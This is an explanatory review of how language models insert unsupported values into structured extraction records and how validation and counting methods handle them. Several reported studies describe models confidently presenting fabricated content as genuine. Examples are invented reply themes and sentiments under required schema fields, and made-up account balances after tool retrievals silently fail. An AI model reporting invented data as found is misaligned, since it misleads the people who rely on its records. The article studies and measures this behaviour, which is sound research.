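# Hallucinated items in structured annotations by language models, and how validation after extraction removes them

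## What structured annotation is and which errors count as hallucinations

Information extraction is the task of turning ordinary text into records that a computer can search, count and compare. It dates from the late 1970s. From 1987, teams in a series of research competitions called the Message Understanding Conferences wrote programs that read naval messages and news reports and filled in a template for each one. For an article about a terrorist attack, the template included the perpetrator, the victim, the weapon and the date. Researchers and companies now use large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time, for much of this work. These models need far less preparation than the older programs did, but they sometimes fill in a template with information that is nowhere in the text.

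A structured annotation is a machine-readable record of facts extracted from a document, which is called the source. A schema sets the record's form by specifying which fields it has and which values each may take. A single extracted unit is called an item. An item can be the value of a field, an entity (such as a person, drug or company), a citation, or a triple, which links a subject to an object through a relation, as in *patient, takes, metformin*. Many systems write the record in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields.

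### Marking text and generating it

Taggers, the older kind of program, attach labels to words in a sentence. A tagger can choose the wrong label, start a name one word too early or miss the name altogether, but it cannot return a word that is not in the sentence, because it only marks the input. A language model writes the record as new text, so it can include words that the source does not contain. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) sorts the mistakes of both kinds of system into eight types, using a sentence about the football club Inter. In one type, the output lists "Milan" as an organisation, although the word is not in the sentence.

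Codes raise the same problem. SNOMED CT is a catalogue of clinical concepts, each with its own number. A language model generates the number piece by piece instead of picking it from a fixed list, as a classifier does, so it can produce one that belongs to no concept. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, had GPT-5.2 and two Claude models code hospital discharge summaries. Without a lookup step to supply candidate codes, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes the models returned did not exist in the edition the researchers used. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival system, but anyone with the catalogue can check whether a code exists.

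A model that can invent entities may still do so rarely. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to copy out each sentence with brackets around the entities, and found no errors of the "Milan" type on a standard set of news sentences. Its typical mistakes were wrong labels (38.2% of its errors) and brackets around phrases that the reference did not count as entities (25.2%, against 11.1% for an older model). Omissions made up 45.5% of the older model's errors and 13.7% of Llama's. The format may partly explain the absence of invented entities, since the model had to reproduce the sentence around every entity, which a free-standing JSON list does not require.

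### One note and five items

Take an invented clinical note: "Patient denies chest pain. Started metformin 500 mg twice daily. Father had a stroke." The schema asks for the patient's medications, conditions and allergies, and a model returns this record:

```
{
  "medications": [{"name": "metformin", "dose": "500 mg", "frequency": null}],
  "conditions": ["type 2 diabetes", "chest pain", "stroke"],
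  "allergies": ["penicillin"]
}
```

The record holds five items if the drug and its dose count as one. The note supports metformin 500 mg. The penicillin allergy is invented, since the note contains nothing about allergies. Type 2 diabetes is a reasonable inference, because doctors mostly prescribe metformin for that disease. But they also prescribe it for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome, and the note gives no diagnosis.

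The chest pain and stroke errors are harder to catch because both terms appear in the source text. The patient denies chest pain and the father had the stroke, so the record has a negation error and a wrong-role error. Specialists in clinical text call the missing information the assertion status of a mention. *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* describes a collection of Chinese medical records in which each risk factor is marked as present, absent, possible or not associated with the patient. Its example of the last category is a patient whose brother has diabetes. *ClinicalBench* (2026) has seven categories, including family history. Physicians labelled 189 mentions to test its classifier. Explicit negation such as "denies" is apparently the easy case, since the classifier recognised negation with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses,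 with 1 as perfect) of 0.97. More than half of its errors, 11 of 20, came from hedging words such as "likely", which led it to mark mentions as possible when the physicians had judged them present.

The record also contains an omission, which is a fact in the source that the record should include but doesn't. The note gives the frequency as twice daily, but the frequency field holds null. Null is an escape value, a permitted answer that lets the model report that a fact is absent, and it would be correct if the note gave no frequency. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, an evaluation of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, distinguishes omissions from unsupported assertions and contradictions. Penicillin would be an unsupported assertion, and chest pain would be a contradiction.

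### Support by the source and truth about the world

A hallucinated item is one that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. For example, if a record lists type 2 diabetes but the clinical note does not support that diagnosis, the item is hallucinated even if the patient has the disease, because nobody can confirm it by checking the record against the note.

The distinction comes from work on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and counted any part that the article did not support as a hallucination. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the article, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it. One of their examples is a summary that dates a London mayoral election to 2016, which is correct but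 not stated in the article. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary, though over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the 2020 models were wrong. Accepting true additions is defensible for a news summary, but much less so for a medical record, whose users take each field as a report of what the note contains.

An item can also match the text the model was given and still be false. Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to collect scanner settings from brain-imaging papers. One paper gave an angle of 7 degrees, with a small raised zero in place of the degree sign. Converting the PDF to plain text turned this into "70", and the model reported 70. Comparing the item with the converted text would not reveal the mistake.

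How much inference "support" allows is a matter of judgement. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, on discharge instructions for patients, sets a similar limit, counting as hallucinated any clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. Entailment is the stricter test, because a text entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the text is. For example, a dose of 500 mg twice daily entails 1,000 mg a day. A prescription for metformin does not entail diabetes, though an annotator who interprets "can infer" loosely might accept that diagnosis as supported.

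Requiring exact wording causes the opposite mistake, which is to count correct items as hallucinations. Financial reports often leave out the subject of a sentence or use a pronoun, and a model that extracts triples tends to put the company's name there instead. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) found that exact text matching greatly overstates the number of hallucinated subjects in such cases, because the name is missing from the sentence even though the meaning is intact. Similarly, "Started metformin" has no subject, but adding "patient" as the subject of the triple doesn't make it wrong. Correct triples can also be counted as errors because they are missing from the answer key. In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) compared extracted triples with an existing database of facts about people, had an annotator check the apparent false positives against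 the text, and added the correct ones to the reference.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, attribute much of the disagreement about what counts as a hallucination to evaluations that don't state what they treat as true. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to name its reference and to specify in advance which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

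Their definition needs care when applied to extraction, because it covers only claims that are false by the reference and classes claims that the reference doesn't settle as "unknown". The note doesn't mention allergies, so the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin is unknown. The item is false if it is read as a claim that the note records such an allergy, which is how anyone who uses the record as a digest of the note reads it. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, separates hallucination from factual error, but treats the model's training data as a source alongside the user's input. By that standard the diabetes item might not count as a hallucination, because medical texts often mention metformin and diabetes together.

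### Where studies of extraction draw the line

Turner and colleagues use one of the narrowest definitions. They had GPT-4o name the types of scan in a paper, copy out the scanner settings, match each group of participants to one of 41 diagnostic labels, and count the participants in each group. They classify output as a hallucination only if it does not exist within the task, such as a label missing from the permitted list. In pilot work, GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4 made up diagnostic terms in the style of that list. GPT-4o did not, and the researchers conclude that hallucination played little role in their results.

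The model labelled two of 25 papers as reporting resting-state scans, which record the brain while the participant performs no task, when they reported none. Turner and colleagues class these as false positives, since resting-state imaging is a real type of scan and was on the list. For the scanner settings, the model's answers differed from the reference in 35 of 792 places. On inspection, 17 of the 35 were right or a sound reading of the paper's notation, and several others resulted from ambiguities in the papers. The definite errors included values that the model had copied from the wrong scan in two papers. Judged by whether the paper supports them, the two resting-state labels and the misplaced values are all hallucinated items. There are still few of them, so the favourable verdict on GPT-4o mostly stands, although the model did not avoid hallucinations entirely.

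Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) define hallucination differently in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*. The paper is a protocol, with no results yet, for searching hospital records to find patients with an often-missed connective tissue disorder. It counts output as hallucinated if it does not correspond to the input text or to the schema, and it plans a safeguard against each kind. The model must return every concept as a tagged stretch of the note, and a program discards any stretch that does not match the note word for word. Labels such as "present" or "absent" are produced with constrained decoding, which lets the model emit only tokens that keep the output valid under the schema. The researchers call any error that remains within these limits a modelling error.

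Chest pain from the example would therefore pass as grounded, because the phrase is in the note and "present" is a valid label. The patient denied the symptom, so the mistake counts as a modelling error. A system could get every negation wrong and still have a hallucination rate of zero. Arvan and colleagues intend to report modelling errors separately and break them down by cause, including wrong polarity. The father's stroke seems harder to handle under their protocol, because its three assertion labels are present, absent and hypothetical, and none fits a relative's illness.

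Other studies define hallucination differently. Born and colleagues reserve the word for codes that do not exist and call a real but wrong code an alignment error. The choice matters because when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the exact phrases to code, 13.6% of its codes did not exist, and roughly another 41% were real codes that disagreed with the reference. (Much of the reference came from the company's own software, which the researchers admit favours their system, so some of the 41% may be differences in level of detail.) *GPT-NER* (2023), an early attempt at entity recognition with GPT-3, uses "hallucination" more broadly for over-prediction in general, as when the model labelled the name "Hendrix" a location. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) counts only relations that a model assigns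 to two entities that have none, so its rate excludes wrong relations between entities that are related.

The metformin record shows how much these definitions differ. The last column assumes that all the conditions and allergies are on the permitted list.

| Item | Support by the note | Arvan and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin 500 mg | Supported | Correct | Correct |
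| Type 2 diabetes | Hallucinated | Hallucination | False positive |
| Chest pain | Hallucinated | Modelling error | False positive |
| Stroke | Hallucinated | Modelling error | False positive |
| Penicillin allergy | Hallucinated | Hallucination | False positive |
| Hallucinations | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The hallucination rate for this one record is therefore 80%, 40% or 0%, depending on which errors count as hallucinations, even before a formula for the rate is chosen. The omitted frequency does not count as a hallucination in any column.

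### From extraction to review

A validator is any check, run after extraction, that keeps, flags or deletes items. Most pipelines start with the checks that take the least computation. A program first checks whether the record is well-formed JSON, whether its fields match the schema, and whether each value is on the permitted list, if there is one. All five items pass this format check. The program then looks for each item in the note. It deletes type 2 diabetes and penicillin, which have no match, and keeps chest pain and stroke.

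The check for support takes more work because it requires reading the evidence passage, the piece of source text offered as support for an item, and deciding whether it supports the item. Often a second language model, called a judge model, makes this decision. "Patient denies chest pain" does not support chest pain, and "Father had a stroke" does not support a stroke in the patient. If every check works as intended, only metformin is left for a human reviewer. "Twice daily" is still missing because each of these checks starts from an item already in the record. A reviewer who looks only at the surviving items will not find it either, so somebody has to read the note.

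## Why models produce values that the source does not contain

In the metformin example, the model returned a penicillin allergy that the note does not mention. The form may have caused this error, because models tend to fill in the fields they are given. The model may also have used something it learned in training, inferred a value from the rest of the note, or misunderstood what the field was for. Researchers have tested the effect of the form directly by changing the output format while keeping the input the same. Most experiments on what models remember from training use question answering instead of extraction, and they show a real but mostly indirect effect. For inference and misunderstood fields, researchers have counted errors but run few experiments that isolate the cause.

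### Forms with no room for a missing fact

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tests 13 models with questions that the input cannot answer. One set of inputs is 40 social media posts, each with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one example) but without the text of any reply, and the model has to describe how people are reacting. The other set is 20 customer support tickets that give details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but have the words "call audio not transcribed" in place of the conversation. Any specific claim about the replies or the customer's words must therefore be invented, so a program can score the JSON answers without anyone judging whether the source supports them.

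Each model answered the same question in prose, in JSON where every field accepted an escape value ("insufficient_evidence" or null), and in JSON with required fields, which the schema does not allow the model to leave out. The required fields were a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote, and none accepted an escape value.

The table gives the percentage of answers with fabricated content for the posts without replies. The first four models are commercial, and the other nine are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Three of the open-weight models share the last row because their results were identical. Each model's figures come from 40 trials, except the JSON figures for Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

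| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
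| Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 made something up in all 40 records with required fields, but in only one of 40 prose answers and none of the 40 records with escape values. In one record, it described opinion as mixed and listed three themes from replies it had never received.

On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 again fabricated values only when the fields were required, and how often it did so depended heavily on the type of field. It invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials, complaints in three, and a quote in none. The quote field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available. The sentiment field was an enum, which accepts only values from a fixed list, so the model could not write a disclaimer there. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

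Usman also told six of the models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six, including GPT-5.5. No model can follow both an instruction to leave sentiment out and a schema that requires it, and these four followed the schema. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by returning null in every field, and Opus 4.8 did not fabricate with or without the instruction. There were only ten trials per model, so the test could have missed smaller effects.

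### How much of the fabrication the form explains

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The results for GPT-5.5 support this well, but those for most other models do not. Eight of the nine open-weight models fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so required fields could not make them much worse. The ninth, Gemma 4 e4B, rose from 65% in prose to 100% in JSON. Sonnet 4.6 fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose. The main problem with these models is that they describe reactions they have not seen, whatever the format.

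Small models do not always make up a missing value when they respond in prose. In one case from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user told Qwen3-8B to fill up a car without giving an amount, and the model responded with a question about how many litres to add.

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 have low fabrication rates with required fields mainly because they did not return the record. Haiku answered all 40 requests with prose explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly, and Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects JSON treats either reply as a failure. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination that produced neither fabrications nor broken records.

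The 100% figures are also partly true by definition, because if a required list of sentiments has no escape value, every valid record contains an invented sentiment. The rate with required fields therefore measures how often a model returns a valid record instead of refusing, and a high rate does not mean that the model failed to detect missing replies. GPT-5.5 evidently detected them, since it used the escape value in all 40 trials where one was available.

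The scoring and the way the models were run may both have affected the size of the contrast. A judge model scored the prose and could let a cautious guess pass, while the program that scored the JSON counted any concrete value. Usman also ran the four commercial models through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add instructions that users cannot see. Usman argues that hidden instructions would make the contrast smaller, but instructions written for a coding assistant could just as well encourage the model to return exactly the format the user asked for.

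How often a model fabricates values also depends on the subject of the text. The Claude models never fabricated values for the support tickets in any format, although Sonnet 4.6 did so in at least 90% of its answers about the posts. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, came out before autumn 2026, and later models may behave differently.

### What constrained decoding changes

In these trials the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it, so a model could still reply in prose. Constrained decoding prevents this. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The decoder discards the tokens that would break the schema and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.

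Suppose a model must label the sentiment of replies it has not seen, and assigns 60% to "not stated", 25% to "mixed", 10% to "positive" and 5% to "negative". If the schema does not include "not stated", the decoder discards it, and the other three rise to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The record will probably contain "mixed", and nothing in it will show that the schema excluded the model's most likely answer.

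Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove when a constraint is harmless. If Y* is the correct answer and has T tokens, its probability under the constraint is

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where P(Y*) is its probability without the constraint, and Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. No Z_t can be greater than 1, so the constraint cannot make the correct answer less likely. However, the proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer. If it does not, the probability of a correct answer is zero. A required field with no escape value creates exactly this situation whenever the source lacks the fact. In experiments on mathematics and letter puzzles, where the constraint did allow the correct answer, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding did at least as well as free generation with the same prompt and output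 format.

Usman repeated the test on posts without replies, using constrained decoding and five open-weight models. The models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value in the schema, as the proof would predict, and in 100% with one. In about 200 trials, they never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, a less important field. Usman suggests that the models use the escape value only where they can still give an answer. But these models had already fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, which suggests a simpler explanation. They probably gave "insufficient evidence" a low probability in any format, and permitting a token does little to raise its probability.

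Constraining a model's output can also make it less likely to choose an escape value. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had three small Qwen3 models choose one of ten software tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Each model received 200 requests with a suitable tool and 200 without, in both English and Korean. In English, the smallest model correctly declined 65% of the time when it could write freely, and 35.5% when the decoder allowed only the ten names and "None". Limiting the answer to one line accounted for only 6 of the 29.5 percentage points lost.

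With the constraint, the models correctly declined to name a tool clearly less often in four of the six combinations of model and language, and clearly more often in none. They also chose the right tool more often when there was one, so the constraint made them more inclined to name a tool in general.

Lee's findings are compatible with the proof, which counts an answer as correct only if it has the exact form that the constraint requires. A model can decline in many ways, such as "There is no suitable tool", but the constraint allows only "None". If most of the probability is on other wordings, the decoder discards it, and the name of a tool may become the most likely choice. Lee's exploratory analysis fits this explanation, since the size of the loss was unrelated to the amount of probability that the constraint removed until that amount reached about half, after which the loss rose steeply.

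*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) also traces the distortion to how much probability the model assigns to the allowed continuations. It proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft before filling in the form. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised a small model's share of correct and valid answers from 15% to 39%. Every problem had an answer, so the test did not measure whether a draft would also help a model leave a field empty.

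Some models also fail to use an escape value in ordinary extraction. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* tested Qwen2.5-14B on 1,475 pairs of scientific terms with no relation between them. The permitted labels included "no relation", but the model assigned a relation to 1,430 of the pairs (96.9%).

Asking for JSON can change what a model writes, even when the format is not enforced. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared free answers to open-ended prompts such as "Pick a word" with answers requested in JSON. The JSON answers were more conventional. Their average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, was 1.58 bits, compared with 1.80 for free answers. Only six of the 44 models showed a clear change individually. The effect also appeared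 with XML but not with YAML or CSV, which suggests that it comes from training models to use software tools. Models may also tend to fill an unanswerable field with the most common value, although the experiment did not test such fields.

### Facts supplied from memory

A model can also add a fact from its training that the document does not state. Relation extraction models showed signs of this before the current models existed. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) reports that, for many sentences in a standard test set, a model could predict the correct relation from the two names alone. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that links Switzerland to the relation "countries of residence" in a sentence that does not mention residence, because the two often occur together in training data. GPT-3.5 had the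 same weakness. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) replaced the names with placeholders, which reduced the model's rate of memorised answers in relation extraction by up to 17.6 percentage points more than the best rival method did.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, ran a controlled test on nine more recent models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. A model that relied only on the text would do equally well on the original and fictitious versions.

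The questions closest to extraction are those whose answer is stated in the text and changes with the replacements. All nine models did worse on these questions with the fictitious versions, by 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for six of them. However, the models rarely answered with the real-world fact. It accounted for at most 1% of their wrong answers to these questions and at most 3.2% of those to questions that required reasoning. Familiar names seem to help a model process a text, and without them it makes more mistakes of other kinds.

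Other questions in the test asked for information missing from the text, much like an annotation field that the source cannot fill. If models fill such gaps from memory, they should decline to answer less often when the text is about a real subject than when it is about a fictitious one. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint of this, but it was not statistically significant. When the unanswerable question also required reasoning, five of the nine models showed the opposite pattern, correctly declining less often with the fictitious texts.

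*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) also found a small effect when models turned triples into text, the reverse of extraction. When the triples contradicted real-world facts, the output scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. The drop was three to four times larger with a different judge model. Earlier estimates vary far more. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites one study in which models kept to the memorised answer in 47% of cases and another in which they followed the text in 96%, and attributes the difference to the quality of the altered texts.

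The most direct figures for extraction with current models come from a software vendor's blog post, Scidonia's *Ghost Entities*. Three models extracted entities, events and relations from eight documents and had to cite a supporting phrase for each item. The cited phrase did not support 11.5% of GPT-5.4's relations, compared with 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. On a Wikipedia article about language models, GPT-5.4's rate was 73.2% (169 of 231 relations). With only eight documents, one such article can account for much of the overall rate. The typical error was to link a paper to its author but cite a phrase that contained only the title, as with Tom B. Brown and the paper that introduced GPT-3.

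Scidonia concludes that GPT-5.4 knew the authors from training. This is plausible, but the test shows only that their names were missing from the cited phrase. Wikipedia articles normally list authors in their references, so the names may have been elsewhere in the document. The company acknowledges that some of Claude's unsupported entities, including *South Park*, do appear in the article, so Claude cited the wrong phrase for them rather than adding them from memory. Deleting the authors' names from the whole document and repeating the extraction would distinguish between the two explanations. Scidonia asked the models to check each item against its cited phrase, which cut GPT-5.4's rate of unsupported relations from 11.5% to 0.2%. This check removes facts that are in the document but wrongly cited, as well as facts the model remembered.

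*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that models with web search wrote the most accurate bibliography entries for papers with more than about a thousand citations, and did much worse on recent and little-cited ones. The models may partly be relying on memory of famous papers, but those papers are also easier to find online.

### Inference and misunderstood categories

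Some unsupported values are reasonable guesses from the text. In one of Usman's tickets, the customer had called three times before and the priority was high, and GPT-5.5 gave the sentiment as "frustrated", as a human clerk might well have done. The model gave a value because the field was required, and it probably chose this one because of the earlier calls and the high priority. Usman does not report a version of the tickets without those details, so the explanation for the choice of value is untested.

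*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated survey of tools that collect data from research papers, lists implied information, missing information, numbers and complex descriptions among the conditions under which studies have reported hallucinations. In medicine, whether inferring implied information is an error depends on the task. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that evaluations of clinical notes should distinguish medical inference from fabrication, because clinical reasoning always involves some inference. The type 2 diabetes in the metformin record would then be a different kind of mistake from the penicillin allergy, and perhaps not a mistake if the user wanted likely diagnoses.

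A model can also find the right passage but apply the category incorrectly. *Med-HEAL* (2026), a collection of errors by medical models, includes a case where a model was asked for a patient's final diagnosis and answered pneumonia, which was only the initial working diagnosis. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic papers. In the more difficult fields, the models often assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, mixing up the patient's first surgery and a later revision. Most of the flawed answers in that study were partly correct but left out a minor detail, such as a range. Complete inventions were a much smaller problem.

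*Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) reports similar proportions from a small manual audit of the subjects, relations and objects in triples linked to failed fact checks. The source text fully supported 80.2% of these elements, and 4.2% had no basis in it. The remaining 16% or so distorted the source's meaning or were more general than the source. The system that produced the triples has several safeguards against fabrication, so other systems may produce more unsupported elements.

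Weak knowledge of a field could also lead a model to misuse categories. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to extract triples from papers about diabetes. The triples scored 40.2% for factual accuracy and 43.0% for correct use of relations. The researchers attribute the errors to sensitivity to the prompt, shallow knowledge of the subject and invented relations, but these scores do not show how much each contributed.

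Such error counts show that misplaced and distorted values are common. To show that a misunderstood category caused them, a researcher would have to change only the field's definition and measure whether the errors decreased.

### Sources with almost no content

Models have returned diagnoses from clinical notes that contained hardly any text. A schema with required fields could cause this, but models also invent values for empty sources when they answer in prose. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances in simulated company systems that always returned something unusable. Under a typical set of instructions, 14.1% of the model's answers were false. Of these 97 answers, 96 presented an invented value as genuine, and one gave a made-up reason for not having a value.

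The rate of false answers depended mainly on whether the system reported the failure. When the system returned an error status, the model never gave a false answer. When the status was "ok", the rate was 45.3% if a redaction mark replaced the value, 23.3% if the value was corrupted, 8.1% if the result was empty and 3.5% if the text broke off before the value. Redacted or corrupted content apparently misleads the model more than missing content does. These rates include answers that repeated the damaged content as the value. In extraction, such answers would be faithful copies of a bad source, so the share of invented values is lower.

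Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. False answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The status works like an escape value, but the small models in PhantomFill hardly ever used the escape value they were given. Gemini 2.5 Flash may be better than those models at recognising that data is missing. The order may also matter, because the model has to decide whether it has data before it writes a value.

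Models can invent values even when given a long document, if it lacks the kind of fact that the schema requires. According to *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, models fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials invented typical trial details when processing papers about other kinds of study. Models without such fine-tuning have also made up numbers of participants.

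## How hallucination rates are calculated before and after validation

Hallucination rates for the same output can differ by a factor of several, depending on whether researchers count the fields that the model correctly left blank. The rate after validation is harder to interpret because a validator deletes some correct items along with the hallucinated ones.

### Four ways to count the same errors

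The rate per item is the number of hallucinated items divided by the number of items the model returned, which gives the share of entries in the finished database that are unsupported. The rate per field divides the number of hallucinated items by the number of fields in the schema, including those the model correctly left blank. The rate per empty field is the number of invented values divided by the number of fields for which the source has no fact, so it measures how often the model fills in a field it should have left blank. The rate per document is the share of documents with at least one hallucinated item. When one document produces several records, some researchers calculate this rate per record instead.

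Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, had GPT-4o collect details of measuring devices, such as air-pollution monitors, from 20 research papers. The schema had 38 fields per sensor, from the model name to the warranty period, and the prompt told the model to write "N/A" when the paper did not give the information. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever the model filled a field that should have been "N/A", and divided the count by 38. One invented value therefore gives a rate of 2.6%. If only ten fields should have been "N/A", dividing by those ten instead would give 10%. The researchers mention this alternative but prefer the fixed denominator because the number of empty fields varies from sensor to sensor.

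Most of the fields were in fact empty. Papers rarely mention a sensor's output voltage or warranty, and the published counts imply that about 30 of the 38 fields had no answer for an average sensor. The model found 29 of the 36 sensors and invented 39 values for them, which gives these rates:

| Rate | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per field | 1,102 fields (29 × 38) | 3.5% |
| Per empty field | About 870 empty fields | About 4.5% |
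| Per item | About 270 returned values | About 14% |
| Per record | 29 sensors, of which 18 had an invented value | 62% |

Only the 3.5% is the study's own average. The rates per empty field and per item are estimates, which assume that the 29 sensors had as many empty fields on average as all 36 did. All four rates describe the same output, but the rate per field is the easiest to lower without improving the output. Adding ten obscure fields that the model leaves blank would lower it without removing any invented values from the database.

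Correct blanks seem to have raised the study's precision too. Precision normally means the share of returned values that are correct. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues give the same figure for precision as for accuracy for every sensor, which makes sense only if they counted correct blanks as correct values. Their table also lists four invented values for each of four sensors from one paper, but gives each sensor an accuracy of 0.97, which allows only one error in 38 fields. If the accuracy is right, the total is 27 invented values instead of 39, and the rate per field is 2.5%.

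### Omissions and broken records

The average excludes the seven sensors that GPT-4o missed because they have no hallucination rate. A model can avoid hallucinations by returning less, so an evaluation also has to count omissions.

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a test of extraction from PDF files such as loan agreements and company reports, distinguish three states of a field. For the frequency of a drug, they look like this:

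```
{"frequency": "twice daily"}     present
{"frequency": null}              null
{}                               missing
```

An error is an omission if the reference has a value but the output lacks the field, and a hallucination if the reference is null but the model returns a value. A program that treated null and missing fields alike could not distinguish a model that marks a fact as absent from one that skips the field.

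Ferguson and colleagues count an accuracy error when the reference and the output both have a value but the values differ. A dose copied from the wrong drug would be an example. It is also a hallucinated item, but a rate based only on empty fields would exclude it. The sensor study's rate also excludes such errors, because the study counts a wrong value in a field that the paper does answer as a false negative, together with omissions.

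Lists need another method because they don't have a separate field for each possible item. The allergy list in the metformin record, for instance, has no penicillin field that could be null. ExtractBench uses a judge model to pair each item in the output with one in the reference. Unpaired reference items are omissions, and unpaired output items are possible hallucinations. Each correct pair that the judge misses adds one false omission and one false hallucination.

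An evaluation also needs a rule for output that is not valid JSON or does not fit the schema. ExtractBench counts every field in such a record as incorrect. Under this rule, 4.6% of all fields passed, compared with 72.9% of the fields in valid records. Ferguson and colleagues warn against relying on the higher figure, because the models mostly produced valid records for the easier documents.

Keeping broken records in the denominator lowers measured accuracy, but it also lowers the hallucination rate, because a record that a program can't read adds no hallucinated items. For example, Usman's 13% rate for Claude Opus 4.8 with required fields is based on all 53 trials, including 39 in which the model broke the format. Of the 14 records that a program could read, seven (50%) contained fabrications.

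*EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) excludes broken records from the denominator. The test has 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams, with some of the evidence removed or contradicted. A model must return a record with its answer, the sources it relied on and whether it abstains. The record counts as hallucinated if the model answers when it should abstain, cites a source it was not given or states a wrong value. A record with several of these mistakes counts once, so the rate is per record. The rate excludes some errors, such as citing a source that was available but irrelevant.

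Excluding invalid records from the hallucination rate also excludes any hallucinations in them. TLive-Omni-9B, an open model for livestreams, produced 3,081 valid records and had a hallucination rate of 21.5%. If none of its 101 invalid records contained a hallucination, the rate across all records would be 20.8%, and if all of them did, it would be 24.0%. The range is narrow because about 97% of the output was valid. In ExtractBench, only about half was valid, and at that level a 20% rate among valid records would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 10% to 60% across all records. Shan and colleagues therefore publish the share of valid output next to the hallucination rate. They also report how often a model abstains when it has enough evidence to answer. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate of the ten models, 11.3%, but it declined to answer 22.3% of the answerable questions,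 compared with 16.2% for GPT-5.5.

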